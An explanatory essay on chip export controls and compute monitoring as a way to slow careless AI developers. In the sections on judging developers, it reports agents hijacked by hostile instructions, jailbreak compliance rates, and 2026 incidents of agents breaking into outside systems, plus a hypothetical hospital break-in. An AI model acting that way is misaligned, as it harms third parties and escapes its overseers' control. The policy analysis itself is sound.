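# Compute Monitoring and Chip Export Controls as a Way to Slow the Least Careful AI Developers

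## Computing power, chips and the case for slowing some developers

Companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running enormous calculations on specialised chips. A few firms in a few countries make those chips, which gives governments a possible point of control. An export control requires a government licence before anyone can send listed goods, software or technology to a particular place or user, or for a particular use. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022, citing national security, and in November 2026 it announced a licence rule for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

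Some researchers and company heads hope that controls of this kind, and systems that would track chips after their sale, could also slow the least careful developers, so that others have time to make the technology safer.

### Compute, training and inference

In AI, "compute" means both the amount of calculation that goes into a system and the hardware capacity to do it. The amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOPS, the number of these operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two and notes that regulatory proposals use both, with figures such as 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips and 10²⁵ FLOP for a model. A cluster that sustained 10²⁰ FLOPS would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

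The three technical ingredients of AI are compute, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds human talent, which all three require. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. This happens on AI chips, which are processors for parallel arithmetic such as Nvidia's H100. A large training run needs many thousands of them in a cluster, where they work as a single system. Running a model after training is called inference. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular model serves many users at once, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference took up most of the available AI compute. Developers also use compute for research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes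 how they test training recipes before starting a long and costly run.

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times as much, to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That was the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026. By its estimates, the run took 246 million hours of work by a single H100, so 100,000 of those chips would have needed a little over three months. It also estimates that the run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 31 average wind turbines produce in a year, and cost $490 million.

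All of these figures are estimates, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use. The Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI itself calls vague. When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its data, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Developers spend so much on compute because it has improved their models. Scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many models, relate a model's error to its compute by a power law: each time compute grows by a given multiple, the error falls by about the same proportion. Each further reduction of that proportion therefore requires multiplying compute again. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The amount of computation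 a dollar buys has grown much more slowly, doubling every two to two and a half years by the estimates that Sastry and colleagues cite, so most of the growth has come from buying more chips. More compute does not guarantee a better model, though. Transformer notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

### Who makes the chips

The leading designers of AI chips are the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI's notes on the industry, Google works with partners including Broadcom, and Amazon with partners including Marvell and Alchip. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

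Most of these firms own no factory that could make their chips, so they send their designs to Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Japan supplies much of the raw material, including the wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals that coat them, according to *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an industry analysis of uncertain authorship.

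The processor works through data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. South Korean firms, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the HBM market. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the memory and processor into one unit. The main technique is TSMC's CoWoS, so the chip returns to Taiwan for this step.

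Memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply that year, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processor wafers. Advanced silicon was plentiful, and most of it went into other products. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of the four designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

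Finished chips go into data centres, most of which belong to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The data centre that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. Many developers rent chips, so a chip's owner and its user are often different companies.

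The United States holds the two ends of the chip supply chain, design and data centres, while the factories, the lithography machines and most of the memory are in allied or friendly places. China has its own chain, in which Huawei designs chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China's best products are well behind the leading edge and in limited supply.

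### Four properties of compute

The idea of governing AI through its hardware is older than the current controls. Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to recognize it. Their own paper of February 2024 gave the idea its standard form. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, research institutes and several universities, and they differed widely on which policies, if any, would be desirable. They argued that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

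Large computing clusters are detectable because they use a lot of power and need industrial buildings with permits and a power connection. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another plant, and a satellite picture of the building doesn't show which models run there.

Computing power is also excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Only one developer can use a chip at a time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them for free once they are published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

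Quantifiability is perhaps the easiest of the four properties to understand. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's skill.

The last property is that the supply chain is concentrated. One firm makes the lithography machines and one makes most of the chips, so a government has few companies to deal with, and a buyer those companies refuse has few alternatives. New suppliers cannot appear quickly because the cost of entry is high.

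Sastry and colleagues graded each ingredient, and the trained model that results, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

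These are the paper's judgements, not measurements. The paper concludes from them that a state could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer capacity toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules, including rules against reckless development. The argument for slowing careless developers builds on this last use.

### The argument, premise by premise

Advocates rarely set the whole argument out in one place. Put in order, it has five premises.

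1. Some developers are markedly less careful than others, and outsiders can tell which. Care here means the effort a developer spends on preventing harm from its systems, relative to how capable they are. A developer who trails in capability may be careful, and the leader may not be. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) why such differences would matter: in his view the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

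2. These developers need chips that a few states can withhold. The scaling laws and the shape of the supply chain are the grounds for this. It applies to large general-purpose models. A small system for one dangerous task may need little compute, and Sastry and colleagues concede that chip policy will not catch it.

3. They cannot cheaply get round the denial. A developer who cannot buy the chips might smuggle them, rent them in another country, turn to domestic manufacturers, or train a model to imitate the output of a stronger one, which the industry calls distillation. The premise allows for some evasion. It requires only that evasion cost enough to leave the developer short.

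4. A shortage of chips delays them. Less compute need not mean proportionately less capability, since engineers can learn to do more with each chip. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and the best Chinese models at about six months behind the best American ones. That gap is not itself the delay in question. The relevant delay is the difference between when a developer reaches some capability and when it would have done so with all the chips it wanted.

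5. Somebody uses the delay to make AI safer. This could happen in two ways. Other developers might publish safety methods, or build defences, before the slower developer arrives at a dangerous capability. Or the leaders, with less fear that a rival will overtake them, might slow down themselves. At Davos in January 2026 Amodei said that companies cannot slow down because adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reported.

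Each premise can be partly true, and a weakness in one weakens the next. If a third of the blocked chips arrive by other routes, the shortage is milder, the delay is shorter, and there is less time for safety work. The fifth premise, unlike the others, concerns people the controls do not restrict. Denying chips to some developers does not oblige well-supplied laboratories to use the months gained for safety research.

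The value of a delay may also depend on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He thinks people can learn a lot about this from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

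Proponents often add that the tools for tracking chips could support limits on leading developers as well as careless ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that states could use checks on compute to detect breaches of an AI agreement and to show their own compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues go furthest, proposing a worldwide "pause button" that would use chip registries, licences and hardware limits to stop any training run above a set amount of compute, whoever the developer was. Withholding chips could not limit the leaders on its own because they already own the largest stocks, so the limits would have to govern how they use the chips they have.

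### Three aims that share one tool

People who favour chip controls have different aims, and a single speech or statute may appeal to several of them. One aim is to keep a national lead. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that export controls are meant to keep democratic nations at the forefront of AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this aim as well as a political one.

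Another aim is to deny an adversary the military use of AI in weapons, intelligence work and cyber operations. Who the user is and what the system does matter more here than who is ahead in general capability. Compute is also a blunter tool for this aim, since specialised military systems are among the cases where Sastry and colleagues expect that a small amount of compute could pose a major risk.

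The aim behind the five premises is to reduce the risk of accidents or loss of control, regardless of a developer's nationality. If there were a careful laboratory in Shanghai and a careless one in California, a government that wanted only a national lead would supply chips only to the one in California, while a government that wanted only to prevent accidents would supply only the one in Shanghai. A government that values a lead for its own sake will try to keep it, whereas one that wants a lead for safety must be ready to give up some of it by going slower.

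Advocates have a reason for wanting both a lead over China and a slowdown. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei in February 2025 how he could warn against a race and also support export controls, he answered that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Anthropic has since argued for tighter controls so that democracies can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck contest. In this argument the lead is a means to safety, provided that whoever holds it slows down. Amodei's plan of September 2026 would slow the American companies and, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, restrict chips and chipmaking equipment so that China does not overtake them meanwhile. Observers disagree about how much of the lead such a slowdown would use up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down,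 what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that it would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese developers are short of chips and learn so much from American models.

The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. A Chinese official who reads the plan that way has little reason to believe American talk of safety is sincere, and also limiting the leading developers would require that official's cooperation.

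## Who the least careful developers are

A government that wants to slow careless developers has to identify them first, and there is no agreed test for doing so. Whether a developer is careful enough depends on what its models can do as well as how much effort it puts into safety. A week of safety testing may be plenty for a model that writes product descriptions, but it is not enough for one that can break into a corporate network.

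Developers' safety work addresses two problems, misuse and loss of control. To prevent misuse, a developer trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and blocks customers who keep making them. To prevent loss of control, it limits what its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) can access, monitors what they do, and stops them when they stray. A developer can do well at preventing misuse but badly at preventing loss of control. Outsiders can test misuse protections more easily because they mostly need access to the model, whereas control depends on what happens inside the company.

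### Behind, foreign and open

People sometimes call a developer careless when they mean that it trails the leaders, is foreign, or gives its models away.

A developer that trails in capability isn't necessarily less careful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). That figure doesn't measure DeepSeek's precautions. A trailing developer can manage with fewer precautions for a while, since its models can do less damage. Its care matters more once it reaches the capabilities that already worry people in the leaders' models.

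A developer's country is not enough to tell how careful it is either. Three of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) received failing grades: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France.

Carelessness is harder to judge when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back, see what people do with it, or stop them from retraining it to remove its refusals. This hardly matters for a weak model, and American companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracked models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Its summary, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reports that open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall and scored notably lower only on biological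 risks. But a refusal score is weaker evidence of safety for an open model, because users can train the refusals away. Whether a release is careless therefore depends on what the model could do without its safeguards, and on whether the developer checked. Chinese officials seem to have made some such judgement about DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they did not think it too dangerous to let anyone download these models.

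### Published safety frameworks

The easiest check is whether a developer has published a frontier safety framework. This document names the capabilities the company considers dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets thresholds for them, and states what the company will do if a model crosses one. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese company.

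AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although it called compliance patchy worldwide. Shanghai AI Lab, which the Chinese state backs, did publish a risk management framework with Concordia AI, along with results from its own tests. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

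A framework is evidence of what a company intends, and the company can change its intentions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. A framework may also be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with numerical thresholds but noted that its framework did not specify how crossing one would lead to any precaution. Sorting developers by whether they have a framework would class xAI as careful and every Chinese developer as not careful, and the documents can't support that conclusion.

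### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using published material and a questionnaire to the companies. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

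| Developer | Country of parent company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | D | Yes |
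| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

No developer did well. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced systems under control, was a D+.

Disclosure has a large effect on these grades. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and several others depend on what a company chooses to publish. The grades for current harms rest partly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run on the models. In that category, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind but above Meta. In information sharing, they were five steps below the same two American developers. The comparison is rough, because current harms also covers lawsuits and military work, which may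 have lowered some American grades. Still, it suggests that part of the gap between the leading American companies and these two Chinese ones comes from how much they publish.

The index also measures something different from care as defined here, because the reviewers graded companies against absolute standards. A company with few precautions can fail whether its models are modest or powerful, though the risks are far greater if they are powerful. Small gaps between companies' grades also deserve little weight. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven reviewers agreed that Z.ai was ahead of xAI or were divided.

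The reviewers also hesitated to credit the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for their own conduct, because they thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. This distinction may not matter much to a government that cares only about accidents, since a precaution required by law protects people as well as a voluntary one, but it does matter if the law leaves out a risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

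### Tests of the models

Tests avoid some of the problems with disclosure. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. In a simulated environment, agents running on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow hostile instructions meant to divert them from their task. Some of the diverted agents sent fraudulent emails or handed over passwords.

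These big differences are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak in 2025, but they do not show that American developers in general are more careful. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the index, and CAISI did not include xAI or Meta. CAISI's choice of models followed from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

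A later test is harder to interpret. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the testers had switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure their capabilities, so the exercise does not compare precautions. The public versions of those models keep their safeguards, so Kimi K3 may be more likely to attempt an attack for an ordinary user, even though it is less capable.

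Concordia AI's monitor comes closer to measuring care because it scores each model's capability and safety separately and applies the same tests to American and Chinese developers. In its 2025 results, risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas it tracks: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Risk from the DeepSeek and Qwen families rose and then fell in the first three areas. Loss-of-control risk from xAI's Grok rose sharply. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on a test of resistance to 31 ways of getting around refusals, which fits what CAISI found.

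Benchmarks like these measure how a model behaves when someone questions it. They show little about how well a company guards its weights or supervises the agents it uses internally. The testers may also be biased, since Concordia AI works with Chinese laboratories and the American testers work for a government that competes with them, but neither set of results simply favors the testers' own side.

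The government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has also been critical of Chinese models. It tested 15 of them in July 2025 and rated two as high risk and nine as medium, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It left most of the results anonymous, so a foreign government could not use them to tell developers apart.

Chinese safety practices have also changed since then. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Its autumn issues covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Kimi. A rule based on tests from 2025, or even July 2026, could punish a developer for a weakness it had since fixed.

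### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached outside systems without permission that year. All four companies had published safety frameworks, and they hold the top four places in the index, which stopped collecting evidence before the summer.

The incidents count against the frameworks because the companies did not keep their agents inside the limits they had set. Slowing careless developers is meant to prevent failures of this kind. Under the relative definition of care, a company whose agents can break into other people's systems needs controls strong enough to contain them, and in these cases the controls were too weak.

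The four may not be the least careful developers in the world. An agent has to be quite capable before it can break into anything, and a company that runs more agents has more chances of an accident. Outsiders learn of an accident only if the company, the victim or an investigator reports it. Suppose one developer runs 100,000 long agent tasks in a year, has one break-in for every 10,000 tasks and reports them all. Another runs 10,000 tasks, has one break-in for every 1,000 and reports none. Each has caused ten break-ins, and the second developer's agents break in ten times as often per task, but the public record shows ten break-ins for the first developer and none for the second.

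Companies that disclose their problems also give critics material to use against them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026) describes Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, which revealed an unreleased model more capable than any the company had released and new concerns about how its models behave. If a government denied chips because of such disclosures, other companies would learn to publish less. But it could hardly ignore a break-in just because those responsible had admitted it. One option is to treat silence as a bad sign and require every developer above a certain capability to report incidents, which would make a clean record better evidence of care.

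Both American and Chinese testers have found that leading Chinese open-weight models had poor safeguards against misuse. Leading American developers have better safeguards, but they are known to have lost control of agents. It is much less clear how often Chinese laboratories lose control of theirs, because they publish so little about it.

### Nationality as a stand-in for care

American chip controls sort developers by the country of their headquarters. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that advocates of governing AI through compute were at first concerned about misuse by anyone, and narrowed their attention to China as a state in the years before the first controls of October 2022.

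The index suggests that a developer's country is a rough guide to how careful it is. The five American developers average 1.8 points and the three Chinese ones 0.7. But if a government wanted to slow the five developers that score below 1, a rule against Chinese developers would catch Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and miss xAI and Mistral. Missing xAI would matter more because its Grok 4 training run was so large.

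The rule would not affect any company with a good grade, since no Chinese company has one. On this evidence, the careful Chinese laboratory that critics worry about is still hypothetical. But the rule gives Chinese companies no reason to become careful. Z.ai, unlike xAI, answered the institute's questionnaire, and it then released a model in stages, but neither step makes it easier for the company to get American chips.

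Defenders of the rule can reply that a licensing officer needs an answer for each shipment. Officials can look up where a company has its head office, but grading its care is harder. The Future of Life Institute needed seven experts and relied on months-old evidence to grade nine companies, four of which ignored its questions. If chips depended on the grade, companies would also start writing safety frameworks to score well, which is easy to do. This is a strong argument against licensing by overall grade, but a weaker one against simpler conditions, such as whether a developer lets outsiders test its models before release or reports serious incidents within a fixed time. Officials could check those too, although they would need the developer's cooperation.

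Another reply is that nationality matters in its own right, because a company can only be as careful as its government allows. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Anthropic, by contrast, has shown that an American company can refuse its government. It turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. But this reply applies more to military use and political control than to accidents, because both the Party and a laboratory that serves it still have reasons to keep the laboratory's agents from getting out of control.

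US officials go further and call the Chinese models the dangerous ones. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a narrower claim, that one Chinese company's models were easier to misuse and hijack than those of two American companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in a November 2026 interview of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but it gives no example. The Kimi K3 test makes his claim plausible, since the model would attempt an attack and sometimes succeed. The test also showed that American models were the most capable attackers.

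In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. American export law can therefore be used against an American developer because of what its model can do. Anthropic held the highest grade in the index, so in this case too the law did not single out careless developers.

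### A hard case

Suppose a developer called Harrow has the most capable model in the world. It publishes a detailed safety framework and lets outsiders test its models. During an internal exercise, its agents break into a hospital's computers, and Harrow reports this within days. A second developer, Pell, is a year behind. It has no safety framework, doesn't answer questionnaires and has never reported an incident. Both want more chips, and a government that only wants to prevent accidents can slow only one of them.

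Pell looks worse than Harrow on frameworks and grades but better on incidents. Pell's clean record is weak evidence, because its agents may have done something wrong without anyone noticing. But Harrow's break-in is a known failure with a more powerful system, and next year's model will be even more capable. If Harrow cannot explain what went wrong and show that it has fixed the problem, it should slow down first, despite its good paperwork.

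Harrow already has plenty of chips, so limiting what it may train until it repairs its controls would work faster than denying it more chips. Chip controls suit Pell better, because Pell still needs the computing power to build the capability that makes Harrow dangerous. But they could backfire. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people argue American limits on compute leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for safety testing. If Pell responded to a shortage by cutting safety tests instead of training runs, chip controls would make it less careful even as they slowed it down.

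The government could instead offer Pell chips if it admits outside testers and reports its incidents. If Pell refuses, that is better evidence of carelessness than its silence was. If it agrees and the testers find adequate safeguards, a government concerned only with accidents has no reason left to deny it the chips. Neither conclusion depends on where Harrow and Pell are based.

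## What the chip export controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export rules for chips and decides on licence applications. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, but not on whether the buyer tests its models or reports its accidents.

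A licence requirement can amount to a ban or restrict exports much less, depending on how BIS reviews applications. It reviews some under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, and others case by case, with no presumption either way. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

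Export controls are narrower than sanctions, which can bar almost all dealings with a person or country, including payments. A Chinese laboratory that cannot get AI chips may still be free to buy ordinary American laptops. Tariffs are taxes on imports, so anyone who pays them gets the goods. Domestic AI regulation requires developers to do things such as test a model before its release, whereas export controls only affect what hardware they can get. Export controls also don't restrict an American company that installs its chips at home.

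### Goods, users and uses

BIS gives each kind of controlled item a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Its main measure of a chip's performance is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can perform about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is about the same. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely for doing less precise arithmetic.

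The strictest rules cover Country Group D:5. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), these are the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules add Macau by name.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies, institutes and people who cannot receive specified goods without a licence, even if others in the same country can. BIS added 140 names in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A listed company can easily get round the restrictions if it can buy through a subsidiary. BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that change from 10 November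 2025 until 9 November 2026.

An end-use control requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows the goods will go to a forbidden use, whoever the buyer is. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs.

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so these controls would have little effect if US law covered only goods that leave the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in factories that depend on American equipment. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need a BIS licence even if it never passes through the United States. It remains under US control inside a foreign-made server (The National Law Review, 2026). BIS widened the rule in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct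 Product Rule Additions* (2024), which also covered chipmaking equipment.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first broad controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The rule also covered supercomputers, as BIS recounted in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

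At first a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits, one on its processing power and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections. They were as fast as the originals at the arithmetic used in AI, and Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection limit and relied on TPP, with a main threshold of 4,800, and on performance per unit of chip area, which caught smaller chips that a buyer could combine. BIS also required licences for chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by ordering through its Singapore branch. A dispute arose three years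 later over whether the phrase also covered renting chips.

BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage, a purpose that has little to do with accidents.

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), went much further. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could receive unlimited quantities, while BIS would by default refuse licences for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, enough for about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that amount if its government made security commitments that satisfied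 Washington. Small buyers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, and it offered companies larger allowances if they met conditions on security and on where they kept their chips. These conditions came closer than the other rules to tying chips to a company's conduct, but they concerned guarding chips and weights rather than preventing accidents. BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would replace the rule, which it formally rescinded in November 2026.

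### The opening to H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. BIS put the change into law in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it reviews license applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming it will deny them.

The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is over three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit. The policy did not cover Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose B200 chip has a TPP of about 36,000.

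Sellers could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers, and they had to submit the chips for third-party review and check their buyers. Trump also tied approval to a 25% fee for the US government, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Supporters said the terms protected national security without giving the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Critics in Congress thought the chips would speed up China's military and AI work.

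Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026). It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. As of 4 December 2026, the administration's policy still allowed H200 sales case by case.

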